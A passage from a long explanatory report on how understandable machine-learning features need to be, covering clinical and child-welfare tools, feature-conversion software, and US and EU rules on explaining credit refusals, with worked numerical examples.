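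A signature is enough to establish who answers for a model, even if the person who signs doesn't understand it, but working out who was at fault requires knowing what went wrong. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees had built a model to detect faults in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money, so an engineer who stops one has to tell a manager why. A plausible but false reason might satisfy the manager, but it wouldn't help the engineer prevent the same failure in future.

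An expert looking for errors needs a true explanation in familiar terms. I2, who worked in healthcare, took results to a domain expert and rebuilt the model if the results did not make sense. A data scientist at another healthcare company told Hong and colleagues that discussions with other staff sometimes revealed incorrectly coded features.

A partial explanation of the model can be enough. The head of machine learning at an internet company gave people guarantees, such as that higher grades or a higher score on the law school admission test would never count against an applicant. Her team could build this restriction into the model, so the guarantee held exactly, however complicated the rest of the model was. People found it persuasive and could compare it with their own idea of how admissions should work.

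Teaching was a large part of the consultants' work at IBM. I1 called the team "educators" and preferred to build models by hand so that clients could look "under the hood". *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling* (Kross and Guo, 2021) describes this kind of client work as an "outer loop" around the technical steps of data science. Consultants can leave details out, but what they teach has to be true because clients will reuse it. The experts interviewed for *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) similarly accepted starting with a short, plain-language explanation if users could get at the underlying reasoning, but they objected to simplifying so much that it misrepresented the model.

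### Why not just ask for the score?

If a good story is enough to win approval, perhaps clients should ignore explanations and ask how well the model performs, since a test score doesn't depend on how persuasive the presenter is. I10 trusted accuracy alone, and the students put performance at the top of their cards. An AI safety expert in the car industry told Habiba and colleagues that a system's inner workings could overwhelm users, and suggested giving users measures of performance and robustness they could understand.

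Clients also accept decisions from people who cannot explain their reasoning well. The head of machine learning pointed out to Hong and colleagues that her team knows what data a model has seen, but nobody knows what a human decision maker takes into account.

*Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) makes a more demanding version of this argument, proposing that trust in agents that explore data should depend on how good, repeatable and robust to changing conditions their analysis has been shown to be. Most of the agents in its benchmark were too unstable to replace human analysts with confidence. A client who applied this standard would therefore be harder to convince than one who wanted only a persuasive explanation.

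The usual reply is that a model can score well for bad reasons. Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *More Than "Means to an End"*, give an example from HACHI, which they used to predict traumatic brain injury in children. In HACHI, a language model reads doctors' notes and proposes yes-or-no questions as features, which clinicians and data scientists then review. One question was whether the note mentioned a brain bleed. According to Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, its weight of 1.74 was the second largest in the first version, after 2.70 for loss of consciousness.

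But the information about bleeds came from the diagnostic test itself, and the model was supposed to help doctors before that test, a problem called data leakage. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 children have an injury and that the notes of 90 of them mention a bleed, because doctors added the test result later. Setting aside 200 records for testing the model would not expose the leak, since those notes also contain the later results. The feature would pick out about 90% of the injured children in the held-out records but none in the emergency room, where no one has written down a result yet. Once the team noticed the leak, it removed the contaminated cases and started again.

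In the next round, the team noticed that some features captured how doctors write notes rather than the patients' conditions. For example, one question was whether a note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, rather than whether the child's score was abnormal. Such a feature can predict well until the model moves to a hospital where doctors write notes differently.

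The shop's feature has the same weakness. Suppose the website starts logging customers out sooner, so that each visit becomes two, with half the purchases in each. The average within each visit stays about the same, but the feature now adds up twice as many averages. A typical customer's value rises from 530 to 1,060. With a weight of 0.05, that adds 26.5 points to their risk score, raising it from 20 to 46.5 even though their behaviour has not changed. Last year's data would not show this problem, but someone who knew that the feature depended on the number of visits might have anticipated it.

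A score also can't show that a model was built for the wrong objective. Sivaraman and colleagues imagine a medical researcher whose AI agent produces a model with excellent results. The researcher cannot tell whether the agent has found a real effect or misread the request and solved a slightly different problem. The HACHI team found that its model had an AUC of 0.93 on one hospital campus but 0.71 on another. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The team decided that the gap between campuses was unfair and changed the objective to make performance more equal.

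This last example partly supports the other side, however, because a test score, split by campus, revealed the gap. Better testing would also have exposed the leak. If the team had run the model on new patients, using only what doctors had written before the scan, the "brain bleed" feature would have been useless and accuracy would have fallen. So the reply works against relying on a single score from old data, but much less well against relying on a trial under real conditions. Sivaraman and colleagues also worked on HACHI themselves, and they do not compare their reviewers with a team that saw only test results. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure how much such reviews improve an analysis.

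The reply also fails if the explanation is false or the reader can't judge it. The team caught the leak because "brain bleed" is a plain description and someone knew when that information becomes available. They might have kept the same feature if it had been labeled "x3". Sivaraman and colleagues warn that explanations written by language models may make people rely more on a system without accurately reflecting how it reached its answer.

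Readers can also be mistaken. A consultant interviewed by Hong and colleagues called a client's false belief about the business a "superstition". An expert with such a belief may reject a feature that works, and good test results are then the best argument for keeping it.

How much a client should rely on scores depends partly on how soon a real test can produce results. A shop that uses a model to choose advertisements can compare sales within days, so it would lose little by ignoring explanations. A lender that makes three-year loans may have to wait three years for full results. By comparison, each round of reviewing HACHI's features took the team one to two hours.

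## Child-welfare screening and four other field projects

The data scientists at IBM had to guess what their clients would understand. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead worked for about a year with people who use a model's output: 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. These screeners read reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate.

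Mistakes in either direction can do lasting harm. If screeners dismiss a true report, a child may go on suffering or even die, while investigating innocent parents can distress the family and damage the parents' careers. Most investigations find no abuse or neglect. Of every 100 reports that American child protection agencies received in 2018, they investigated 56 and found abuse or neglect in about nine.

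The county's model is a lasso regression, a kind of linear model that gives many features a weight of zero. It uses 461 features, such as the ages of the child and parents and the family's earlier referrals, to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Screeners see this estimate as a score from 1 to 20.

A team of screeners spends five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing what they call risk factors, such as a very young child, against protective factors, such as a trusted adult in the child's life. In a first trial, three teams each reconsidered seven to nine past cases with the model's score but no explanation. They tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their judgement. One team said it did not understand what the score meant well enough to use it accurately, and wished it knew how the model had arrived at it.

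### What the screeners found helpful

The researchers then built a tool called Sibyl. Its main screen lists the features with their SHAP contributions to a child's score, with those that raise the score in red and those that lower it in blue. On other screens, users can change a feature's value to see how the score changes, look at past children with the same score, or see which features most influence the model overall. The researchers left a screen of similar past cases out of the study because screeners had warned that judging a family by its resemblance to another could lead to bias.

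Twelve data or social scientists tried the tool first, followed by 13 of the screeners. They read descriptions of real referrals, decided whether the county should investigate, and answered questions about each case.

| | Screeners | Data or social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Case analyses completed | 73 | 75 |
| Found the list of contributions helpful | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Found the past children with the same score helpful | 20.5% | 8.0% |
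| Found changing the values helpful | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Found the overall importance of features helpful | 0% | 0% |
| Used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" | 15.6% | 46.4% |

To protect families' privacy, the researchers gave the cases artificial feature values that resembled real ones. The decisions therefore had no known right answers, so the study could not test whether the tool improved them. The study also had no comparison group that saw the score without the explanations.

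The scientists, who had no screening experience, relied on the model about three times as often as the screeners did. One scientist used the score "as a justification for screening out" a case (deciding not to investigate it) without looking at all the features in detail.

The screeners also wrote down what made them trust the model more or less. Zytek and colleagues counted 41 reasons for trusting it and 12 for distrusting it. In 13 of the 41, the score or its explanation agreed with what the screener already thought. That is a weak reason to trust a model, since one that shared the screeners' mistakes would also agree with them. Another 21 answers cited the list of contributions. Some of these named particular features, but five were about how many there were, such as "Very few risk factors". Counting features can mislead, because the number depends partly on how the developers divided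 up the data.

### Features that people had made by hand

Zytek and colleagues later concluded in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that most of the confusion and distrust in this project came from the features, not from the type of model or explanation. The screeners' written answers only partly support this. Of the 12 reasons for distrust, five were that the model had missed something important or given a factor the wrong weight, but three were simply that the score seemed wrong. The complaints about the tool's design are better evidence because nearly all were about features.

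People had selected these features by hand and described them in plain English, but one still read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". A busy reader has to stop and work out that the child is not in the case as somebody's brother or sister. The wording comes from one-hot encoding, a routine conversion in which developers replace a column such as "role of child" with a separate true-or-false column for each possible role, because many models accept only numbers.

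The tool included a child's age both as a number and as a series of true-or-false age groups. An age group could contribute a lot to the score while the numeric age did not, which looked like a contradiction.

Another feature recorded that both parents' dates of birth were missing. Its large blue bar meant that it lowered the child's score, and one participant could not imagine how missing dates could be protective. Perhaps the county lacks birth dates mainly for parents who have had little contact with its services, and it rarely removes children from such families. Or the link may be an accident of past record-keeping and could vanish once the county starts filling in the dates. The participant had no way of knowing whether the link was accidental, and a clearer label would not have helped.

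The word "protective" may have made matters worse. The researchers had borrowed it from the screeners because a "positive" contribution to a risk score sounds like good news, even though it means higher risk. But to a social worker, a protective factor keeps a child safe, while a blue bar only shows that a factor lowered the model's score.

Users also thought features connected with food aid were irrelevant, but one screener listed "benefits", presumably welfare payments, among the risk factors that had increased their trust.

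These 461 features caused this much trouble even though they were handmade, so the fact that a person made a feature is weak evidence that other people will understand it. The practitioners in the medal study who relied on the "Creator" icon would have had the same reason to trust all 461.

Researchers sometimes rely on the same distinction. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mention interpretable features, and found 106. Only 30 defined the term, and seven of those defined interpretable features as ones that people had selected or engineered, or ones similar to them. Forty-nine papers claimed to generate interpretable features, but only 18 of them concretely defined what they were generating. Only one of the 106 measured interpretability by testing users.

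### Clinicians, analysts, satellite operators and course designers

*VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a project on heart surgery, used Deep Feature Synthesis software to generate features from the records of 1,826 children, a quarter of whom had developed complications after their operations. The features included the mean, standard deviation and trend of a child's pulse. All six clinicians who advised the researchers wanted to check the original records behind such features. One said that finding those records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.

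Deep Feature Synthesis builds each feature through a known series of steps, so the tool could trace a feature back to the original record and show the two side by side. One clinician used it to examine the case of a two-month-old baby with high average lactate, which builds up in the blood when the body is short of oxygen. The average did not show when the rise began. In the original record, lactate was normal at the start of the operation and began rising after 2 pm. The clinician first blamed the heart-lung machine, which took over at about 3 pm, but lactate was already high by 3:11. A sudden drop in the baby's pulse at around 2:30 seemed a better explanation.

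Original records can also show that a feature is unreliable. While developing the tool, the team found a pattern that looked like a cardiac arrest but came from a faulty sensor. We don't know how often the tool would catch such errors in practice, because Cheng and colleagues report only two case studies, both with clinicians who had helped design the tool.

Security analysts wanted raw data because they had to act on it. Some malicious software generates a long list of web addresses and tries each until it reaches the attacker, who has generated the same list and registered one of the addresses. A model can detect an infected computer from features such as the number of failed requests and how random the addresses look. But Zytek and colleagues report that analysts found the relevant sections of the log more useful than these features, because they needed to investigate the specific addresses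 to find out whether an attack was under way.

Satellite operators had a different problem because some of their data were not real. For *MTV*, Liu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2021) worked with six experts at a satellite company whose spacecraft each send back about 37,000 signals. When readings were missing, the software filled the gap by repeating the last valid one. In one temperature signal, this produced a flat stretch that the model reported as an anomaly. An engineer marked it for investigation, a colleague zoomed in and recognised the flat line, and a third changed the label to "normal".

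Liu and colleagues found that missing values had caused many of the model's alarms. The operators needed a flag on every value the software had filled in, rather than a simpler or better-named feature.

Course designers wanted features further from the raw data. In *Towards Feature Engineering at Scale for Data from Massive Open Online Courses*, Veeramachaneni, O'Reilly and Taylor (2014) built features to predict which students would drop out of an online course, and crowdsourced ideas for them. According to Zytek and colleagues, the most useful features in this field are concepts such as participation, which can combine hours spent watching videos with the number of homework attempts. Users also need to be able to see what goes into these concepts.

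The clinicians and the course designers thus wanted opposite things, which makes sense given their work. A clinician treats one patient at a time and has years of practice reading pulse charts, but no one can read every click in a course with thousands of students.

### Ten properties instead of one

Zytek and colleagues describe such differences with a list of properties instead of the single word "interpretable". The first three in the table below matter mainly to people who build or study models, and the next three to people who use the output. The last four can matter to anyone. Several of the examples come from an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

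| Property | Meaning | Has the property | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Varies with the outcome | "x12", an engineered feature that improves the model | The car's colour |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts it without an error | "Colour is blue", as 1 or 0 | "Colour", as a word |
| Model-ready | Has the final form that the developers used in training | Horsepower on a standardised scale | Horsepower |
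| Readable | Users can tell what the name refers to | "Mother is missing date of birth" | "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | Users would put it this way themselves | "The child has no siblings" | "The child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity that users can reason about | Age | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to believe that it is related to the outcome | Horsepower | Parents' missing birth dates, for a child's risk |
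| Abstract concept | Combines several measurements into an idea that users already have | Participation | Hours of video watched |
| Trackable | Users can trace it to the raw data | Mean heart rate, shown with the original signal | A filled-in reading without a flag |
| Simulatable | Users could recalculate it themselves | "Total miles travelled per year" | "Yearly miles travelled", which could be a total or an average |

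A human-worded feature is always readable, and a simulatable feature is always trackable, but the reverse does not hold. For example, "test grade over time" is trackable because it clearly comes from a student's test grades, but it is not simulatable because the name does not give the formula. Suppose a student scores 60, 80 and 70. If the feature is the slope of a straight line through the grades, its value is 5 points per test. If it is the latest grade minus the average, its value is 0. A teacher could reasonably interpret 5 as improvement and 0 as no change.

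The missing birth dates may be predictive without being meaningful, while other features seem obviously relevant but add nothing to the model. This difference matters for the practitioners' belief that features they understand are more reliable. A practitioner who keeps only meaningful features will avoid some coincidences but also miss any real pattern that nobody expected.

People need different properties in features depending on what they want to do. Developers, who want to improve the model, and theorists, who want to understand how models work, usually need features in model-ready form. Ethicists who check a model for fairness may need that form or a plainer one, depending on their expertise. Decision makers and the people affected by a decision usually need the plainer form.

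Decision makers also differ in the features they need. The screeners trusted their own way of working and wanted the model mainly to point out what they might have missed, so Zytek and colleagues recommend meaningful, understandable and human-worded features for them. Clinicians were used to seeing all of a patient's data, so they needed features they could recalculate from it. People who hope to learn something new about their field may accept a feature that is understandable but not yet meaningful, since finding out why it predicts the outcome is part of their job.

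Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that their list is partial, and it comes from their own experience in five fields. They have not tested whether users make better decisions when features have the recommended properties. Practitioners may find the list most useful as a set of questions to ask before discarding a machine-generated feature. For example, if the feature lacks only a readable name, the practitioner can quickly write one.

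Developers cannot add meaning afterwards in the same way, so they have to consider it when they choose features. In MIT News' *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, Zytek says that the team retrained the child-welfare model using only features that met its definitions, and that the loss of performance was "almost negligible", though the article gives no figures. We would expect a small loss from a model with 461 features, many of which had almost no weight to begin with. A model that depends on a few obscure features could lose much more.

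### Turning a feature back

Developers can often keep a model-ready feature in the model and change only what users see. Suppose the explanation of a child's risk score contains the following rows (the numbers are invented, and contributions are in points).

| Feature in the model | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Age is under 1 | FALSE | −0.6 |
| Age is 1 to 3 | TRUE | +1.4 |
| Age is 4 to 12 | FALSE | +0.3 |
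| Age is 13 or over | FALSE | +0.2 |
| Past referrals, standardised | 1.5 | +2.0 |
| Child has siblings | FALSE | −0.3 |

The third row is especially confusing because it describes a two-year-old as not being aged 4 to 12. It adds to the child's risk because children in that age range have a lower risk than average in this model.

The four age columns come from one fact, so the developer can merge them and add their contributions to get −0.6 + 1.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3. The value for past referrals, 1.5, is the number of standard deviations above the average. If the average and the standard deviation are both 2 referrals, the child has had 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 5 referrals. The contribution stays the same, because rescaling the value does not change how much the feature affected the score. The developer can also turn the false statement about siblings into a true one.

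| Feature for the screener | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The child has had 5 past referrals | +2.0 |
| The child is a toddler (1 to 3) | +1.3 |
| The child has no siblings | −0.3 |

Both tables add up to 3.0 points. The researchers made the same kinds of changes to Sibyl and cut the default list from more than 400 features to the ten that contributed most.

Writing such conversions by hand takes a lot of code, and developers have to write more whenever they try a new kind of explanation. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Python library that does the conversions automatically. In the paper's example, an estate agent looks at a model's estimate of house prices in one part of California. The ordinary explanation lists a median income of 1.23, a latitude and a longitude. Pyreal turns these into an income of $34,231 and the city of San Bruno.

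To test the difference, the researchers recruited 94 people online and asked them to rate explanations of both kinds from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The explanations were about house prices and students' results, but the ratings from people with real estate experience cover only house prices.

| Participants | Converted features | Model-ready features |
|---|---|---|
| 28 with little data experience and none in real estate | 3.06 | 2.40 |
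| 36 with more data experience and none in real estate | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| 30 with experience in real estate | 2.88 | 2.72 |

People used to working with data rated the model-ready version slightly higher. If practitioners share this preference, they may misjudge what a client will find clear. Knowing the field did not make up for a lack of data experience. One person from the real estate industry asked whether −0.62 bedrooms meant that the home had less than one room.

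However, the preference for model-ready features did not appear when 20 new participants saw both versions side by side. Those with little data experience chose the converted version in 110 of 120 comparisons, and the others chose it in 61 of 80. Perhaps people with data experience are so used to standardised numbers that they notice the problem only when they see an alternative.

Converted features also made it easier to criticise the model. Participants with little data experience and none in real estate questioned the model's reasoning in seven comments on the converted explanations, for example by objecting that median income had too much influence on the price. They did so in only one comment on the model-ready version. If this also holds for screeners and clinicians, clear features could help them notice when a model is wrong and make them more willing to use it.

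Conversion works less well for features that summarise many values. Zytek and colleagues note that software may be unable to undo the summary in a list of contributions. It can add up the contributions of four age columns, but it cannot divide an average pulse's contribution among thousands of heartbeats that the model never received separately. The shop's sum of session averages has the same problem. The practitioner could show the sum next to the customer's visits and purchases, as the surgery tool does with a patient's pulse, but would still have to explain why anyone should add up those averages.

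Any conversion also moves the explanation further from what the model computes. Merging age groups loses little that a screener would need, but a broader merger can hide something important. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime and gives Black people higher scores. A dishonest developer could include race in a concept called "socioeconomic factors". If race raised a person's score by 3 points and a steady job lowered it by 3, the explanation would show no effect from socioeconomic factors.

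## Lenders who must tell applicants why they were refused

P12, whose job was building credit scores, wanted explainable features to persuade other people. Lenders in the United States also have to explain their decisions to applicants they refuse, even though they don't need to persuade them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits discrimination in lending, has required lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal since Congress amended it in 1976.

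### What goes into a refusal letter

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. It is not enough to write that the applicant missed the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

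The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters, one with a checklist of 23 common reasons and a blank line for anything else. Lenders may not simply tick the closest reason. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

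This problem predates machine learning. A man named Fischl sued General Motors' finance company over a letter that said it had refused him because "credit references are insufficient." According to the court opinion on Justia, he argued that the actual reasons were his short credit history and the large amount he wanted to borrow on top of his existing debts. The appeals court sided with him in 1983.

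The rules only require a lender to name the factor behind a refusal. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The official interpretation gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that lenders must disclose even if applicants may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. In Zytek and colleagues' terms, the reason has to be readable but need not be meaningful. The duty to give reasons therefore doesn't prevent a lender from using a surprising feature, as long as the lender can say accurately what it is.

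### Two circulars that no longer stand

The CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars, which set out how it thought enforcers should read the law. In the first, in the Federal Register (2022), the bureau wrote that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. Explanations that lenders compute after the fact, as they would with SHAP, approximate the model. The bureau warned in a footnote that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret.

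The CFPB (2024) gave more detailed examples in its second circular, first released in September 2023. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes the profession indicates future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop.

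Practitioners could easily make either mistake with a machine-generated feature. They might replace an awkward feature with the familiar thing it seems to stand for, or describe it so broadly that the description fits almost anything.

Neither circular is in effect as of December 2026. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In its notice, the CFPB (2025) argued that agencies should impose binding requirements through regulations and individual cases, not guidance. The bureau might reissue some of the withdrawn documents later, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*.

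The circulars had created no legal duties of their own, and lenders still have most of the same duties under other texts.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal needs specific reasons | The Act | In force |
| "You did not reach the required score" is not a reason | Regulation B | In force |
| Reasons must match the factors that the lender actually scored | Official interpretation | In force |
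| Ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough | Appendix C | In force |
| A model's complexity is no defence | 2022 circular | Withdrawn |
| Lenders must be able to check after-the-fact explanations | 2022 circular | Withdrawn |
| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | 2023 circular | Withdrawn |

A court could still reach the conclusions in the last three rows, since the rules above them make no exception for complex models. The law firm Venable points out in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that federal and state enforcement continues, as do private lawsuits. But lenders can no longer look up the bureau's views on borderline cases, which include most machine-generated features.

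### From a score to a list of reasons

In this made-up example, a lender awards points for five factors and approves anyone who scores at least 200. An applicant earns $3,000 a month, opened their oldest account two years ago and takes 60 days on average to pay a bill. They score 158, so the lender refuses them.

The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways of finding the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed or among all applicants.

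| Factor | Applicant | Just passed | Gap | All applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to pay bills | 25 | 45 | −20 | 50 | −25 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 44 | −14 | 46 | −16 |
| Income | 35 | 45 | −10 | 65 | −30 |
| Length of residence | 28 | 33 | −5 | 34 | −6 |
| Recent credit applications | 40 | 36 | +4 | 38 | +2 |
| Total | 158 | 203 | −45 | 233 | −75 |

In a points system like this one, the gaps equal the SHAP contributions measured from the same averages. The lender ranks the gaps and lists the most negative ones.

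If the lender gives two reasons, which two it names depends on whom it compares the applicant with. Compared with people who just passed, the applicant did worst on paying bills and account age. Compared with all applicants, they did worst on income and paying bills. A refusal letter based on either comparison would be accurate, but the first comparison shows what kept the applicant from passing, while the second shows how they differ from the average applicant. If the lender gives four reasons, it will name the same four factors either way.

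### One feature made from three

Suppose software replaces income, account age and payment time with a single feature. The software multiplies monthly income in hundreds of dollars by the age of the oldest account in years, then divides by the average number of days the applicant takes to pay a bill.

The applicant's value for the feature is 30 × 2 ÷ 60 = 1. Someone who just passes might earn $4,000, have a six-year-old account and pay within 20 days, which gives 40 × 6 ÷ 20 = 12. The new model awards 86 points plus 4 times the feature's value, so the applicant gets 90 points and the other person gets 134. This 44-point gap equals the three separate gaps combined (20 + 14 + 10), and the applicant's total is still 158.

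The feature is clearly the principal reason for the refusal, so the lender must disclose it. To explain the feature in familiar terms, the lender might try to work out how much each of its inputs contributed.

| Ingredient | Points the applicant would gain by matching the other person on this alone | Points the other person would lose by matching the applicant on this alone | Average over all orders, as in SHAP |
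|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.3 | 12 | 5.8 |
| Age of oldest account | 8 | 32 | 19.1 |
| Time taken to pay bills | 8 | 32 | 19.1 |
| Total | 17.3 | 76 | 44 |

In the first model, raising the applicant's income to the other person's level added 10 points whatever their other circumstances. In this one, it adds between 1.3 and 12 points, depending on the other two inputs. Only the values in the last column add up to the actual gap, and even there account age and payment time are tied for the largest value.

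The lender could name all three ingredients, which would be fair to the first applicant, who did worse than the other person on each of them. But a second applicant might earn $9,000 a month, have a one-year-old account and take 90 days to pay. Their value is also 1 (90 × 1 ÷ 90), so the model can't distinguish between the two. It would be false to give income as a reason for refusing the second applicant, whose high income raised their score.

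The lender would therefore have to calculate the ingredients' contributions again for each person. It is also doubtful whether the lender could then report them, because under the official interpretation the reasons must relate only to "those factors actually scored in the system", and the model never scored the ingredients separately.

The lender could instead put the formula itself in the letter. That would be specific and accurate, and the lender does not have to explain why the formula matters. But Congress also wanted refusal letters to help people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes, and few applicants could use the formula to do either.

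### How lenders can avoid the problem

The lender can exclude the mixed feature and give the model the three original columns. In a points system, this brings back the first table. It may help much less in a random forest or another flexible model, which can learn a similar combination from the three columns by itself. The lender would then have the same problem, but it would be harder to see. Excluding the feature works best if the lender also restricts the model to adding up a separate score for each factor.

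The loss of accuracy depends on how much the combined feature adds to the features it is built from. A lender can measure this by training a flexible model and a restricted one, then comparing them on later loans. Suppose 400 of 10,000 borrowers a year default under the flexible model and 410 under the restricted one, and each default costs $5,000. The restriction then costs $50,000 a year, which the lender can compare with the cost of defending a lawsuit. The child-welfare team lost very little accuracy from a similar restriction, but a lender could not assume the same.

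A lender can also constrain the model so that improving a factor never lowers the score, just as one team ensured that higher grades would never count against a law school applicant. This rules out absurd reasons for refusal, such as paying bills too quickly. It doesn't help explain refusals based on the mixed feature, which already meets the constraint because its value always rises with income, account age and payment speed.

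Other features are easier to handle with reason codes, which are standard phrases that the lender attaches to features in advance. If a model has a dozen features about missed payments, the lender can add up their contributions and report them under one code. Grouping can change how the reasons rank. For example, three features about a customer's accounts that take 6, 5 and 4 points off the score would together outrank an income feature that takes off 12.

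Reason codes work if the features grouped under each code are about the same thing. The mixed feature belongs under three codes. Filing it under "income" would mean choosing the closest code, even though it doesn't fully describe the feature, and a new code such as "financial profile" would be too vague to tell the applicant anything. A lender could accept a machine-generated feature only if somebody can assign it to a single, specific code.

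Even a sensible reason code can misrepresent the model. In a points system, the reasons follow exactly from the scores, but in a more complicated model they depend on the explanation method. These methods often give different explanations for the same prediction, so two lenders with identical models could send the same applicant different reasons.

Lenders can check a reason by changing the factor and running the model again. With the mixed feature, SHAP attributes 5.8 points to income, but raising the applicant's income to the other person's level would gain them only 1.3. Although both figures are calculated correctly, an applicant who took "income" as advice and found a better-paid job would gain fewer points than they expected.

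### Explanations in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the information the GDPR requires.

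In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reports that under the ruling the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court added that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

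An explanation of this kind suits the mixed feature better than a list of reasons. The applicant with 158 points needs a feature value of 11.5 to reach 200. If nothing else changed, the lender would have approved them in any of these cases:

| Change | New value of the feature | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Paying bills in 5 days instead of 60 | 12 | 202 |
| Having a 23-year-old account instead of a 2-year-old one | 11.5 | 200 |
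| Earning $34,500 a month instead of $3,000 | 11.5 | 200 |

All three statements are true of the model, and the lender can make them without splitting the feature's contribution among its inputs. But someone still has to choose which one to tell the applicant. The applicant could realistically act only on the first, and a lender that mentioned only the third would give a truthful answer of no practical use.

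The ruling still stands. However, EU lawmakers were considering changes to the GDPR in August 2026, as Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a right to explanation in Article 86. It applies when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects a person, and DATUREX's *Art. 86 AI Act* gives a credit refusal as an example. The person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that an employee makes with the help of a score, while the GDPR right in the Austrian case concerns automated decisions.

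Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment made in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. The postponed rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its credit model does not yet count as high-risk and that nobody can use Article 86 against it before that date.

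The amendment also largely exempts private companies' systems that are already in use by the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If that exemption covers Article 86, a lender that keeps its old model without significant design changes may owe no explanation under the AI Act even in 2028, though its customers would still have their rights under the GDPR.

### Clear reasons for bad decisions

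A lender can meet all these duties with a feature that is unreliable or unfair. "Type of occupation" is one of the reasons in the CFPB's own sample letters, and every applicant will understand it. But if most people in the occupations that lose points are women, the feature may put women at a disadvantage even if the letter describes it accurately. The CFPB noted in its second circular that using a factor may be unlawful discrimination even when the lender discloses it correctly.

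The circular also cites the Federal Trade Commission's 2008 complaint against the credit card company CompuCredit. The commission alleged that the company had reduced customers' credit limits partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. Customers can easily understand that reason, but its clarity is not evidence that people who go to nightclubs are less likely to repay.

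A lender has to compare the model's predictions with what borrowers actually do to learn whether nightclub spending still predicts missed payments. Refusal letters would not show this, however many the lender sent. If the relationship disappeared next year, the letters would stay the same and would still describe the model accurately.

American banking supervisors have treated checking a model's reliability as a separate task from explaining a refusal. In 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to compare models' predictions with actual outcomes, and to document models in enough detail that people unfamiliar with them could understand how they worked and what their limits were. This documentation was for the bank's own reviewers and for examiners, who could work through a formula that would baffle an applicant. A feature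 could therefore satisfy them and still be impossible to explain in a refusal letter.

Refusal letters can improve reliability in a narrower way, because applicants may notice errors in what the lender recorded about them. Suppose an applicant's oldest account is 24 years old, but somebody typed 2. With the correct age, the model with the mixed feature would have given them 202 points, and the lender would have approved them. A letter that gives "age of oldest account" as a reason lets them notice the mistake and ask for a correction. If the letter gives only the value of the mixed feature, they have nothing to compare it with, and the lender will probably never learn that it refused them because of a typing error.

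## Students judge predictions built on expert and automated features

A lender can accurately describe a feature that no longer predicts who will repay, but people may still take a clear feature as a sign that the model works. Tang and Bosch tested this by showing 179 American college students predictions from models that were about equally accurate but used different kinds of features.

### Pass or fail

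The students judged whether other students had passed a course. The data came from 32,592 students at the Open University and 115 engineering students who had used tutoring software. Some models used features that experts had designed, and others used features from Featuretools or TSFRESH. For each kind, Tang and Bosch picked four sets of five features that gave 70 to 75% accuracy. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

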